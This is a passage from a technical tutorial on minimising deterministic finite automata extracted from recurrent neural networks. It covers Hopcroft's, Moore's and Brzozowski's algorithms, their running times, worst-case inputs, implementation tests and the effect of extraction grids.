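If two halves have the same size, either can go in the waiting set. The set X stays fixed during a pass, so the pass may cut B itself. For a Moore machine, the algorithm starts with one block per output and puts all of them except the largest in the waiting set. Van Rossem and Saxe, who used Hopcroft's algorithm to interpret the automaton from their parity network, give a version that starts with both the accepting and the rejecting block in the waiting set. Starting with both can add passes but doesn't change the result.

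### The eight clusters, pass by pass

A search from cluster 1 reaches clusters 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 6, then 7. It never reaches cluster 8, so this step removes that cluster, along with its wrong transition to a rejecting cluster. The removal has to come before or after splitting, because the splitting procedure compares states only by the strings they accept. If cluster 8 had stayed, the string 1 would have distinguished it from all the other accepting clusters, and the result would have had five states.

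The algorithm looks up arrows backwards, from target to source, so it's convenient to turn the transition table round:

| Cluster | Clusters that lead here on 0 | Clusters that lead here on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 | none | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 3, 4 | none |
| 6 | 5, 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 |

Each block is named by listing its clusters, so 67 is the block of clusters 6 and 7. The accepting block is 12345 and the rejecting block is 67. Block 67 is smaller, so the waiting set starts with (67, 0) and (67, 1).

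| Pass | Splitter | X | Cut | Blocks afterwards | Waiting set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (67, 0) | 5, 6, 7 | 12345 into 5 and 1234 | 1234, 5, 67 | (67, 1), (5, 0), (5, 1) |
| 2 | (67, 1) | 6, 7 | none | 1234, 5, 67 | (5, 0), (5, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 3, 4 | 1234 into 34 and 12 | 12, 34, 5, 67 | (5, 1), (34, 0), (34, 1) |
| 4 | (5, 1) | none | none | 12, 34, 5, 67 | (34, 0), (34, 1) |
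| 5 | (34, 0) | 1, 2 | none | 12, 34, 5, 67 | (34, 1) |
| 6 | (34, 1) | none | none | 12, 34, 5, 67 | empty |

In pass 1, X consists of clusters 5, 6 and 7, which move into block 67 on symbol 0. Cluster 5 is the only accepting cluster in X, so the pass splits block 12345 into 1234 and 5. Block 67 stays whole because both its members are in X. Block 12345 was not in the waiting set with either symbol, so the algorithm adds only the smaller part, 5.

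Pass 2 splits no blocks, because only clusters 6 and 7 go to block 67 on symbol 1. In pass 3, clusters 3 and 4 go to cluster 5 on symbol 0 but clusters 1 and 2 don't, so block 1234 splits into 12 and 34. These are the same size, so either could be added to the waiting set, and the table uses 34.

The remaining passes cut nothing. No cluster goes to 5 on the symbol 1, so X is empty in pass 4. In pass 5, both members of block 12 go into 34 on 0, so the block stays whole. X is empty again in pass 6 because 1 never leads to cluster 3 or 4. If the algorithm had added 12 instead of 34 after the third pass, the last two passes would also have cut nothing, because no cluster leads into 12 on 0 and all five accepting clusters lead into it on 1.

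Each block now becomes a state. Its arrows can come from any member, since all members go to the same block:

| Block | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Verdict | State of the four-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (start) | 34 | 12 | accept | q0 |
| 34 | 5 | 12 | accept | q1 |
| 5 | 67 | 12 | accept | q2 |
| 67 | 67 | 67 | reject | q3 |

Each cut also gives a string that distinguishes the clusters it separates. The first partition is based on the empty string. Pass 1 puts a 0 in front of it, so the string 0 distinguishes cluster 5 from clusters 1 to 4. Pass 3 puts another 0 in front, so 00 distinguishes clusters 3 and 4 from clusters 1 and 2. L* used these strings as its columns when it learned the same language.

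### Why one half is enough

After pass 1, the algorithm never processes block 1234 as a splitter. It can skip this block because, on the symbol 0, clusters 1, 2, 3 and 4 all lead into the old block 12345. Any of them that doesn't lead into 5 must therefore lead into 1234, so the splitter (1234, 0) would separate 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, exactly as (5, 0) does.

The same argument works in general. Suppose the algorithm has finished with the splitter (C, a), so that for every block R, either all states of R lead into C on a or none do. If C is later split into C1 and C2, there are two cases. If no state of R leads into C, then none leads into C1 or C2, and neither half splits R. If every state of R leads into C, then each leads into exactly one of C1 and C2, so splitting by either half divides R in the same way.

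The same reasoning explains why the algorithm starts with only one of the two blocks in the worklist. Every state has a transition on every symbol, so the whole set of states can be treated as C, with the accepting and rejecting blocks as its halves.

If (C, a) is still waiting when C is split into C1 and C2, some blocks may not yet have been split by (C, a). Such a block might contain one state that leads into C1 on a, another that leads into C2 and a third that leads outside C. The splitter (C1, a) separates the first from the other two but leaves those two together. The pseudocode therefore replaces the waiting splitter with both (C1, a) and (C2, a).

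This step depends on the automaton being deterministic. In a nondeterministic machine, a state p may have arrows on a into both C1 and C2, while q has an arrow only into C1. Splitting on C1 then leaves p and q together, but splitting on C2 separates them. Missing arrows are also a problem, because a state without an arrow on a leads into neither the accepting nor the rejecting block. The pseudocode therefore requires a complete DFA, with a trap state added if necessary. Berstel and colleagues mention two later variants that handle missing arrows directly, in time proportional to m log n for m arrows.

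### The invariant behind the correctness proof

It remains to show that an empty waiting set means that no cut is left to make. The proof by Berstel and colleagues rests on an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. For pairs of states, it comes to this:

If states p and q are in the same block, and symbol a leads from exactly one of them into some current block B, then the waiting set contains a splitter with the same symbol a that also separates p from q.

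In the eight-cluster machine, clusters 2 and 3 share the block 1234 after pass 1. On 0, cluster 2 goes to 4 and cluster 3 goes to 5, so the splitter (1234, 0) would separate them. That splitter isn't waiting to be processed, but (5, 0) is, and it separates them too.

The invariant holds at the start because there are only two blocks, both separate the same pairs of states, and one of them is waiting with every symbol.

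Now suppose the invariant holds before a pass, and let p and q be two states that still share a block afterwards. The splitter that the pass processed does not tell them apart, because otherwise the pass would have separated them. Suppose that some block and a symbol c told p and q apart before the pass. By the invariant, a waiting splitter with c also told them apart, and it was not the one that the pass processed. Either that splitter is still waiting, or the pass split its block and both halves are waiting with c. In the second case, exactly one of the two states leads into the old block on c, so it leads into one of the halves and the other state does not. A waiting splitter therefore still tells p and q apart.

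The remaining case is a block that the pass created. Suppose that the pass split C into C1 and C2, and that c leads p into C1 and q elsewhere. If (C1, c) is waiting, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise (C2, c) is waiting, because the algorithm always adds at least one half. If c leads q into C2, then (C2, c) separates p and q. If c leads q outside C, then C separated them before the pass, and by the previous paragraph a waiting splitter separates them. The invariant therefore holds after the pass.

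When the waiting set is empty, no waiting splitter can separate two states in the same block. By the invariant, no block can either, so no further splits are needed.

The algorithm always stops. Each pass removes one splitter, and each cut adds a net one splitter per symbol, either by replacing a waiting splitter with two or by adding a new one. Suppose the machine has both accepting and rejecting states, its alphabet has k symbols, and the final partition has m blocks. The algorithm then starts with k splitters and makes m − 2 cuts, so it runs for exactly k(m − 1) passes in any processing order. The trace has two symbols and four final blocks, so it takes six passes.

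### The running time

The order of processing affects how much work each pass does. A pass with the splitter (B, a) has to look at every arrow labelled a that leads into B, but it must do little more than that. In particular, it must not scan every block in full to find which ones X has cut.

Berstel and colleagues describe how to avoid the scan. The program goes through the states of X one at a time. For each state, it looks up the block, adds the state to that block's list of candidates, and increments the block's counter. At the end, it compares each counter with the size of the block. If they are equal, the whole block lies in X and stays as it is. If not, the program moves the listed states into a new block and leaves the others where they were. In pass 1 of the example, the counter for 12345 is one out of five, so the block is split. The counter for 67 is two out of two, so that block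 stays whole. The program never touches clusters 1 to 4, so splitting a block can be fast even when the block is very large.

It's then enough to count how often the algorithm looks at a single arrow. Take the arrow labelled a from p to q. The algorithm looks at it only when it removes a splitter (B, a) with q in B from the waiting set. The first time this happens, B has at most n/2 states, because only smaller halves enter the waiting set.

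After that pass, the block containing q is B or some part of B. For q to return to the waiting set with the symbol a, the algorithm must split that block, and q must lie in the smaller part. The new splitter therefore has at most half as many states as B had. It may shrink while it waits, but it can't grow. So the successive splitters that contain q and are used with a have at most n/2, n/4, n/8 and so on states. Since a block has at least one state, q can be in at most log₂ n of these splitters for each symbol.

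A complete DFA has kn arrows, so the algorithm examines arrows at most kn log₂ n times. The remaining work, such as reversing the transition table and updating the waiting set after each cut, takes time proportional to kn, so the total running time is O(kn log n).

Removing cluster 8 from the eight-cluster example leaves seven states with 14 arrows. The bound allows the algorithm to examine each arrow up to twice, but it examined nine arrows once each and the other five not at all. Those five go from the accepting clusters to clusters 1 and 2 on the symbol 1.

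The benefit of using the smaller half is clear in a chain of 1,000 states with one symbol, where each state leads to the next, the last leads to itself, and only the last accepts. Every cut takes one state off the end of the chain. With the smaller half as splitter, the algorithm processes single states and looks at 1,000 arrows in total. If it always chose the larger half, it would find the same blocks but look at 498,501 arrows.

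The logarithmic bound is often loose for extracted machines, which tend to have many states but few distinct ones. Each of the k(m − 1) passes looks at no more than n arrows, so the total is also at most k(m − 1)n. For 60,000 states over two symbols, the logarithmic bound is 1.8 million looks. If the smallest machine has five states, there are eight passes and at most 480,000 looks.

Sources disagree about whom to credit with the factor k in the kn log n bound. Berstel and colleagues write that Hopcroft proved the bound for every execution. *Re-describing an algorithm by Hopcroft* (2000) finds that, contrary to common belief, his original version does not meet it when the alphabet size can vary. A later version by David Gries does, as does a new variant from the same article. The derivation above applies to the pseudocode given here. With a fixed alphabet, such as the two symbols of the Tomita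 grammars, k is a constant, so the difference does not affect the asymptotic bound.

### Inputs that reach the bound

To show that n log n is the true worst case, researchers looked for automata on which the algorithm does that much work. The known examples are simple, with a single input symbol and states arranged in a circle.

The cyclic automaton for a word of 0s and 1s has one state per letter. Its single input symbol leads from each state to the next, and from the last back to the first. A state accepts if its letter is 1, so two states are equivalent if reading around the circle from each gives the same sequence of letters.

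Berstel and Carton proposed de Bruijn words in 2004. On a circle, a binary de Bruijn word of length 2^j contains every pattern of j bits exactly once. The word 11101000 does this for j = 3. Its automaton accepts in states 1, 2, 3 and 5. Suppose the waiting set is a queue, so that the splitter that has waited longest goes first:

- The first splitter is 1235, with four states. It cuts both blocks in half, into 12, 35, 48 and 67. The algorithm adds 35 and 67.
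- The splitter 35 cuts 12 and 48 into single states, and the algorithm adds 2 and 4.
- The splitter 67 cuts 35 and also itself, and the algorithm adds 5 and 6.
- The four single states cut nothing.

The splitters contain 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 states in total. Păun (2007), in *On the Hopcroft's minimization algorithm*, proved that every such run on n = 2^j states processes j × 2^(j−1) states, or half of n log₂ n. This is 12 for j = 3 and 5,120 for 1,024 states. Păun also proved that this is the maximum for one-letter machines whose 2^j states form a circle, and that only the de Bruijn automata reach it. On a circle, exactly one arrow leads into each state, so a splitter of r states has r arrows leading into it, and the smaller halves it cuts off hold at most r states together. The total reaches its maximum only if every splitter cuts every block it touches exactly in half and the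 halving continues until only single states remain.

Hopcroft's algorithm takes this long on a de Bruijn automaton only if it processes the splitters in an unlucky order. If the waiting set is a stack, which returns the newest splitter first, the algorithm may take 67 before 35. It then cuts 35 while that block is still waiting, and the total drops to 11. Păun argues that a stack always stays below the maximum, but on eight states a stack run also reaches 12 if the algorithm adds 67 first and 35 second. The stack's advantage grows with size, and later work proved that it brings the time down to linear for families built from de Bruijn words.

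Păun conjectured that some strategy with a stack would minimise every one-letter automaton in linear time. Cyclic automata for Fibonacci words disprove this. The first two Fibonacci words are 1 and 0, and each later word is the previous one followed by the one before it: 01, 010, 01001, 01001010. Castiglione, Restivo and Sciortino showed that on these automata the waiting set never holds more than one splitter, so a queue and a stack behave identically, and the only possible run takes time of order n log n.

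The total for a Fibonacci word is the number of 1s in the word plus the totals for the two previous words. For 01001010 this gives 3 + 5 + 2 = 10, and running the algorithm by hand confirms it, with splitters of 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 states. The rule is the simplest case of an equation in *Hopcroft’s automaton minimization algorithm and Sturmian words*, where Berstel, Boasson and Carton (2008) extended the result to a wider class of words. Each new word in this class repeats the previous one d times and then adds the one before it, and d may change from step to step. They proved that the running time is of order n log n whenever the sequence of values of d eventually becomes periodic. Later work, reported in the survey by Berstel and colleagues, showed that the running time is of this order exactly when the geometric mean of the first i values of d stays bounded as i grows.

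On one-letter machines, a linear-time algorithm published by Paige, Tarjan and Bonic in 1985 can do better than Hopcroft's. It finds the shortest repeating pattern of verdicts on each cycle, then works backwards along the paths that lead into the cycle. In *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022), Groote, Martens and de Vink asked whether this approach could help with larger alphabets. They study bisimilarity, which is the same as state equivalence on deterministic machines, and consider every algorithm that refines a partition using only the information in the current blocks.

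Their first family of hard machines has one state for each string of j bits. The initial partition separates the strings by their first bit. The arrows are arranged so that a valid step can only split a block into two equal halves, according to the next bit. Every algorithm of this kind must then move at least (j − 1) × 2^(j−1) states to new blocks, which is of order n log n for n = 2^j. This family needs more symbols as it grows, but a second family needs only two. The bound holds even if an oracle reveals the equivalent states on the cycles and in their multi-symbol counterparts. A better choice of splitters therefore cannot improve on Hopcroft's bound by more than a constant factor. Groote and colleagues leave open whether a method that doesn't refine a partition could be faster.

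All the cyclic examples above are already minimal, so the algorithm does the most work possible and merges nothing. On an extracted machine with thousands of copies of a few states, it makes few splits and merges most of the states.

### The average case

No general result gives the average running time of Hopcroft's algorithm, partly because the pseudocode allows many different runs on the same automaton. Julien David's *Average complexity of Moore's and Hopcroft's algorithms* (2012) gives a bound for one particular strategy, which *Minimization of automata* also describes.

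David's strategy uses two waiting sets. The algorithm takes splitters from the current set, but when a cut requires adding the smaller half as a new splitter, it puts that half in a future set. Each time the current set is empty, the two sets swap, which completes a cycle. The algorithm stops when both are empty. By the end of cycle k, the blocks separate at least every pair of states that some string of length k or less distinguishes. The number of cycles therefore can't exceed the length of the longest string needed to distinguish a pair of states, using the shortest such string for each pair. For the language without 000, that length is 2.

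In most random DFAs, very short strings are enough to distinguish the inequivalent states. If every complete DFA with n states is equally likely, David's strategy gives an average running time of at most order n log log n. For 60,000 states, log₂ n is about 16 and log₂ log₂ n is about 4, though the bound hides a constant factor. Moore's older method, which recomputes all the blocks in every round, has the same average bound.

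These averages are a poor guide to extracted machines, because transition tables built from a grid or k-means usually contain many copies of the same state, which would not be expected in a random table. The limit of k(m − 1) passes is more informative for such machines because it depends on the number of distinct states needed to recognise the extracted language.

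## Choosing and testing an implementation

The proof of the n log n time bound relies on splitting a block without touching the states that stay behind. If the data structure can't do this, the program still returns the right machine but exceeds the bound. This hardly matters for most extracted machines, because they are small enough for simpler methods. The handling of missing transitions matters more, because it can change which strings the final machine accepts.

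### Splitting a block

*Efficient Minimization of DFAs with Partial Transition Functions* (Valmari and Lehtinen, 2008) describes a compact structure called a refinable partition. One array lists all the states, with the members of each block next to each other. A second array records each state's position in the first, and a third records the number of its block. For each block, the program also stores where its states begin and end in the first array, and where its marked states end.

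To mark a state, the program swaps it with the first unmarked state of its block and moves the boundary one place to the right. To split the block, it turns the marked stretch into a new block and writes a new block number for those states only. In pass 1 on the eight-cluster machine, the splitter (67, 0) marks clusters 5, 6 and 7. Parentheses show the marked states, and semicolons separate the blocks:

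| Step | Array of states |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 4 5 ; 6 7 |
| Mark 5 | (5) 2 3 4 1 ; 6 7 |
| Mark 6 and 7 | (5) 2 3 4 1 ; (6 7) |
| Split | 5 ; 2 3 4 1 ; 6 7 |

Cluster 1 has changed position but keeps its block number. Both members of block 67 are marked, so the program erases the marks without splitting the block. Marking a state takes constant time, and splitting a block takes time proportional to the number of marked states.

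Valmari and Lehtinen use a second copy of the structure for the arrows. Each group holds all the arrows with one symbol that lead into one block, so each group is a splitter. When a block splits, the program marks the arrows into the smaller half and splits their groups. The new groups join the waiting set, while the old groups keep their numbers and stay in the set if they were already there. This covers both cases in the pseudocode without a separate test.

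The running time depends on how an implementation decides which half is smaller. Knuutila's *Re-describing an algorithm by Hopcroft* found that some versions miss the kn log n bound, and some of these measure the halves wrongly. Valmari and Lehtinen explain that comparing the halves by their number of states is safe. Two other measures in use can push the running time to order n³ when the alphabet has n/2 symbols. For 1,000 states and 500 symbols, n³ is a billion, while kn log₂ n is about five million. Knuutila's remedy is to keep, for each block and symbol, a list of the block's states that have an incoming arrow with that symbol. Some authors after Hopcroft had dropped these lists as unnecessary.

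The choice of measure can matter for networks that read words or large character sets.

### Moore's rounds

Edward Moore's method, from 1956, is the simplest alternative. It also starts with one block of accepting states and one of rejecting states. In each round, every state gets a signature made up of its own block followed by the blocks its arrows lead to. States with the same signature form a block for the next round. The method stops after a round that splits no block.

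The seven reachable clusters take three rounds. In the first round, cluster 5 is the only accepting cluster with an arrow into the rejecting block, so the blocks become 1234, 5 and 67. In the second, clusters 3 and 4 lead into 5 on the symbol 0 but clusters 1 and 2 don't, so the blocks become 12, 34, 5 and 67. The third round changes nothing. Each round checks all 14 arrows, 42 in total, while Hopcroft's algorithm checked nine.

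The gap can be much larger. On the chain of 1,000 states, each round separates only one more state, so Moore's method needs 999 rounds and looks at 999,000 arrows, while Hopcroft's algorithm looks at 1,000. Moore's method needs at most n − 1 rounds for n states, so its worst case is quadratic.

Moore's algorithm performs far better on random automata. In *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm*, Bassino, David and Nicaud (2009) proved that its average running time is at most of order n log n for n states. They also timed it against Hopcroft's algorithm on random two-letter automata, using 20,000 for each measurement, and Moore's was faster. *Asymptotic enumeration of Minimal Automata* (2011) shows that David's later bound of n log log n is the exact order of the average when all states are reachable.

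Moore's method also suits extracted machines, though they don't resemble random ones. Berstel and colleagues point out that the number of refining rounds depends only on the language, not on the particular automaton. For the language without 000, the method takes three rounds whether the extracted machine has seven states or 60,000. If the smallest equivalent machine has m states, there are at most m − 1 rounds, because every round except the last adds a block. Each round processes kn arrows, so the total is at most k(m − 1)n, the same upper bound as for Hopcroft's algorithm.

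### Brzozowski's double reversal

Janusz Brzozowski's method minimises an automaton without refining a partition. It reverses every arrow, swaps the start state with the accepting states, and makes the result deterministic, then does all three steps once more.

The reversed machine may have several arrows with the same symbol leaving one state. The subset construction turns it into a DFA in which each state is the set of all states the reversed machine could be in after reading some string.

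Any two of the sets are already distinguishable. Suppose q belongs to the set S but not to the set T. Some string u leads from the original start state to q, and only to q because the original machine is deterministic. Reading u backwards from S, but not from T, can therefore reach the old start state, which now accepts. So the first half of the procedure yields the smallest DFA for the reversed strings, and the second half yields the smallest DFA for the original ones.

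The method takes only a few lines of code once a program has the subset construction, and it accepts nondeterministic input, including an extracted table with unresolved conflicting transitions. However, a nondeterministic machine accepts a string if any path accepts it, so it may accept strings that the network rejects.

The drawback of Brzozowski's algorithm is that its intermediate DFA can be far larger than the minimal one. For example, a DFA needs 22 states to recognise the binary strings whose twentieth symbol is 1. A DFA for the reversed language must remember the last 20 symbols, which takes 1,048,576 states. The second half of the algorithm then reduces these to 22. *Towards a Parametrized Complexity of Determinization* (Baburin and Cotterell, 2026) proves that, for nondeterministic input, even a rough estimate of the running time is PSPACE-hard to compute beforehand, meaning at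 least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A program that uses the algorithm therefore needs a time limit.

### Graphics processors

Partition refinement has a parallel form, since a program can compute all the signatures in a round at the same time. Martens and Wijs (2024), in *An Evaluation of Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimization*, tested four algorithms on a graphics card with 4,608 cores:

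- The leader method compares each state with one chosen member of its block and moves the states that differ into a new block.
- The sorting method sorts the states by Moore's signatures, so a block can fall into many parts in one round.
- The shortcut method first adds arrows for 2, 4, 8 and more repetitions of each symbol, then runs the leader method.
- The closure method works on all pairs of states and takes logarithmic time in theory, but it needs n⁶ processors. It took 67 seconds for 89 states and exceeded the five-minute limit for 144.

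The other three handled far larger machines, with very different results:

| Machine | States before | States after | Leader | Sorting | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci automaton | 317,811 | 317,811 | 5.3 s | 178 s | 0.05 s |
| Machine whose blocks always halve | 8,388,608 | 8,388,608 | 0.17 s | 5.6 s | 1.6 s |
| System model, few equivalent states | 393,147 | 392,175 | 159 s | 1.1 s | over 5 min |
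| System model, many equivalent states | 1,112,491 | 266 | 0.14 s | 0.39 s | 2.0 s |

On the third machine, the leader method needed 175,764 rounds and the sorting method needed 19. Martens and Wijs recommend the sorting method for machines that represent real systems. The machine in the last row is most like an extracted one, and the leader method was faster on it. The extended study, *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*, reports the same pattern. Neither study timed Hopcroft's algorithm on an ordinary processor, so the figures don't show how much time a graphics card saves by comparison.

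### When the choice matters

Extracted machines are usually much smaller than these. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extracted machines of 13 to 518 states from networks trained on the Tomita grammars. Their largest machine, from a network that plays the Atari game Boxing, had 2,621 states.

Moore's method is simpler than Hopcroft's algorithm and fast enough for automata with fewer than about 10,000 states. As a rough estimate, if a program examines 100 million arrows per second and the automaton has two symbols, Moore's method takes at worst about five milliseconds for 518 states, two seconds for 10,000 and 72 seconds for 60,000. Hopcroft's algorithm takes well under a second in all three cases.

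Above that size, the choice depends on the number of distinct states. If a very large machine reduces to a handful of states, both methods are fast because they share the upper bound of k(m − 1)n. Hopcroft's algorithm is worth its extra complexity when the smallest machine is itself large, for example because the grid was too fine or the network never learned a simple rule. With a large alphabet, it becomes worthwhile at a smaller size, because the work in each of Moore's rounds grows in proportion to the alphabet.

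### Machines with several outputs

A network that plays a game chooses among several actions, so its extracted machine is a Moore machine, and minimisation starts from one block per output. The largest block can stay out of the waiting set because each arrow leads into exactly one block, so if splitting by all the other blocks doesn't separate two states, splitting by the largest won't either.

Suppose cluster 5 in the eight-cluster machine outputs "warning" instead of "accept". The starting blocks are then 1234, 5 and 67, the same blocks pass 1 ended with before, and the result again has four states. If clusters 6 and 7 had different outputs, they would stay separate and the result would have five states.

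The outputs determine which states minimisation keeps separate. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) object in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimisation can merge states that differ in meaning. A researcher who wants to keep such states apart can give them different outputs before running the minimiser.

Koul and colleagues also merge input symbols. If two symbols lead to the same next state from every state, one column of the table can serve for both. This matters for games, where each distinct screen may count as a symbol.

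Few programmers need to write their own minimiser for automata with unusual outputs. *Fast Coalgebraic Bisimilarity Minimization* (Jacobs and Wissmann, 2022) presents Boa, a tool that refines blocks by comparing signatures. It handles DFAs, Markov chains and other types, and users can add a new type with a little code. For a Markov chain, a state's signature gives the total probability of its transitions into each block.

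### Missing transitions

A table built from recorded runs may lack some arrows. Suppose that a researcher runs a network only on strings without 000 and extracts this machine:

| State | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | A | accept |
| B | C | A | accept |
| C | missing | A | accept |

There are three ways to treat the gap, and they produce three different machines:

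| Treatment | States in the result | Strings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Send the arrow to a new rejecting trap | 4 | all without 000 |
| Keep the table partial and treat the gap as rejection | 3 | all without 000 |
| Fill the gap with A, B or C | 1 | all strings |

The first two machines accept the same language and differ only in the trap state. The third treatment makes every state accepting and leaves no input that leads to rejection, so all three states become equivalent.

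The first treatment works with any minimiser for complete DFAs. Martens and Wijs used it to turn models of communication protocols into DFAs.

The second needs an algorithm for partial tables, such as Valmari and Lehtinen's, which starts with splitters for both the accepting and the rejecting states. It must first remove every state, apart from the start state, that cannot reach an accepting state. Otherwise the algorithm could wrongly separate two equivalent states because one rejects a string through a missing arrow and the other through an arrow to a dead end.

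The partial version saves most when the table is sparse. Valmari and Lehtinen timed it on random machines against Knuutila's algorithm, which ran on the same machines with a trap state added. For 10,000 states and 1,000 symbols, the partial version took 1.2 seconds and Knuutila's took 6.3 when the table held 10% of the possible arrows. With a full table, the times were 16.4 and 13.8 seconds. In all four of their test series, the partial version was faster when the table was up to 70% full and slower at 90%.

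Treating a gap as rejection gave the right language in the example only because the missing string was forbidden. Suppose instead that the table includes a rejecting trap R for 000 but lacks the arrow from C on the symbol 1. Treating this gap as rejection would exclude 001, which belongs to the language. Filling the gap to get the smallest machine doesn't help either. The arrow should lead to A, but sending it to B, C or R also gives a machine with four states, and each choice gives a different language.

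Free entries also make minimisation much harder. Equivalence sorts the states of a complete table into groups, but a table with gaps has only compatibility. Two states are compatible if no string has known verdicts from both that differ. Let x, y and z be accepting states where, on the symbol 0, y leads to an accepting state, z leads to a rejecting state, and the transition from x is missing. Then x may be compatible with both y and z, but y and z are not compatible with each other. A program has to decide which of them to merge with x, and that choice can rule out others later.

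Pfleeger (1973), in *State Reduction in Incompletely Specified Finite-State Machines*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether the gaps can be filled to give an equivalent machine with k states, so no known algorithm solves this problem in polynomial time. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical, since a ten-state table with ten gaps can be filled in ten billion ways.

Filling gaps is also not minimisation in the strict sense, because a table with free entries doesn't define a single language. Koul and colleagues reduced their machines with Paull and Unger's 1959 procedure for incompletely specified machines. The largest table they reduced had 2,621 states and 2,605 symbols, or 6.8 million entries, and recorded play fills only the entries for state-symbol pairs that occur. Some of the reduction may therefore come from the freedom to fill gaps.

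When the alphabet is finite, the researcher can usually do better by taking a recorded hidden state from the cluster, feeding the network the missing symbol, and seeing which cluster the new state falls in. This shows what the network does, so the researcher doesn't have to assume it.

### Testing the code

A minimiser can fail by merging too many states, which changes the language, or too few, which leaves equivalent states separate. Three tests catch most of these errors, but each misses some that the others catch.

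Running the program on its own output should return the same machine, because no equivalent states remain. This test catches a program that merges states with identical rows but stops after one sweep. It doesn't catch a program that merges too many states, since a machine wrongly reduced to one state would also come back unchanged. It also doesn't catch a program that never removes unreachable states.

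A check by Hopcroft and Karp, also from 1971, can test whether the minimised automaton accepts the same language as the original. It begins with the pair of start states and follows each symbol in both machines to reach new pairs. If one state in a pair accepts and the other rejects, the symbols that led there form a string that only one machine accepts. If no new pairs remain and no such difference has been found, the machines accept the same language.

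For the eight-cluster machine and its four-state result, the check visits seven pairs: (1, q0), (2, q0), (3, q1), (4, q1), (5, q2), (6, q3) and (7, q3). When the result is correct, the check visits one pair for each reachable state of the input, so it is fast. In the extended study of graphics processors, comparing a machine of 1,073,741,824 states with itself took about four minutes.

Minimising both machines and matching up the results is unsuitable here, because the same error in the minimiser could affect both sides. Hopcroft and Karp's equivalence check can't detect when a program merges too few states, so a program that returns its input unchanged always passes.

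One test is to rename the input's states at random and minimise the machine again. The smallest machine is unique up to the names of its states, so the two results should differ only in those names. To compare them, the tester numbers each result's states in the order a breadth-first search finds them, always trying 0 before 1. The two tables must then be identical.

Renaming helps to find errors that depend on the order of processing. For example, a programmer might forget that a waiting splitter needs replacing by both halves and add only the smaller one. This five-state machine is already minimal:

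| State | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (start) | Q | T | accept |
| Q | T | R | reject |
| R | R | S | accept |
| S | T | P | reject |
| T | T | T | reject |

The accepting block PR is on the worklist with both symbols. If the faulty program processes the symbol 0 first, it splits PR into P and R and leaves only one of them on the worklist with the symbol 1. It then merges T with Q or with S, depending on which half it kept, and renaming the states can change which half it keeps. If it processes the symbol 1 first, it correctly returns all five states, whatever they are called. The tester should therefore also shuffle the order of the symbols.

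Random DFAs are poor tests of merging, since more than 99.4% of the states in Valmari and Lehtinen's random machines remained after minimisation. A better method is to start from a known minimal machine, such as the one for a Tomita grammar, replace each state with several copies, and point each copy's arrows to randomly chosen copies of their old targets. Once the unreachable copies are removed, the minimiser must return the original machine. The test set should also include machines in which every state accepts or every state rejects. These leave one of the two starting blocks empty and should reduce to a single state.

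## What minimisation removes from extracted machines

The number of states that exact minimisation removes from an extracted machine depends on how the extraction method chose the states. Minimisation reduced one machine for playing a video game from 373 states to 3, but the merging step found no equivalent states in four converted attention networks with 480 states each.

### Different grids on the same network

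Omlin and Giles illustrated minimisation in 1996 with a network of two hidden units and a grid with q = 3, which has nine cells. The breadth-first search reached six cells, so the extracted machine had six states. It accepted exactly the strings without 000, and minimisation reduced it to the usual four states.

Extracting from the same network with a different q usually gives a raw machine of a different size, and the two transition tables are hard to compare. Minimising both machines shows whether they accept the same language. Omlin and Giles report that the minimised machines may be identical over a range of q.

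For some pairs of grids, there are conditions that guarantee the same minimal DFA. A grid with q = 6 cuts every interval of the q = 3 grid in half, so each fine cell lies inside one coarse cell. If all the hidden states in each coarse cell have the same verdict, and each symbol takes all of them into a single coarse cell, then the fine machine accepts the same continuations from a fine cell as the coarse machine does from the cell around it. Both machines therefore minimise to the same DFA.

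Omlin and Giles trained a network on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state DFA. The machines extracted from it with q = 3, 6 and 8 still differed after minimisation, although all three classified every training string correctly. The q = 3 machine was the DFA that had generated the strings, and the other two made errors on new strings.

By the argument above, some cell of the q = 3 grid must have held hidden states that behave differently. The coarse search missed the difference because it follows only the first vector to reach each cell, and here that helped. The finer search probably followed more of the network's instability, which grows with string length, and created extra states as a result. Minimisation could not merge those states because they accept different continuations.

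### Choosing among machines that still differ

Omlin and Giles tested their rule, which picks the smallest q that fits the training strings, on the same kind of data. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on each of five training sets and extracted a machine at every q from 2 to 10. They minimised each machine and discarded it if it misclassified any training string. The table gives average error rates on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols:

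| Training strings | Network | Machine from the smallest q | Other machines that fit the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 1,000 training strings, the machine from the smallest q made almost none of the network's errors, while the others made nearly as many errors as the network. The training strings could not distinguish these machines, because each machine had classified all 1,000 correctly.

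The rule did not help with networks trained on only 50 strings. Omlin and Giles conclude that the smallest machine always outperformed the network and the other machines, but the last row of their averages contradicts this, although the difference there is not statistically significant. The evidence comes from a single ten-state language.

In every experiment, the chosen machine also had the fewest states of the machines that fitted the training set. Omlin and Giles therefore justify the rule by Occam's razor and suggest that large machines overfit. The number of states can serve as a criterion only after minimisation, because before it the number depends on the grid as much as on the language.

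### Why too many clusters do little harm

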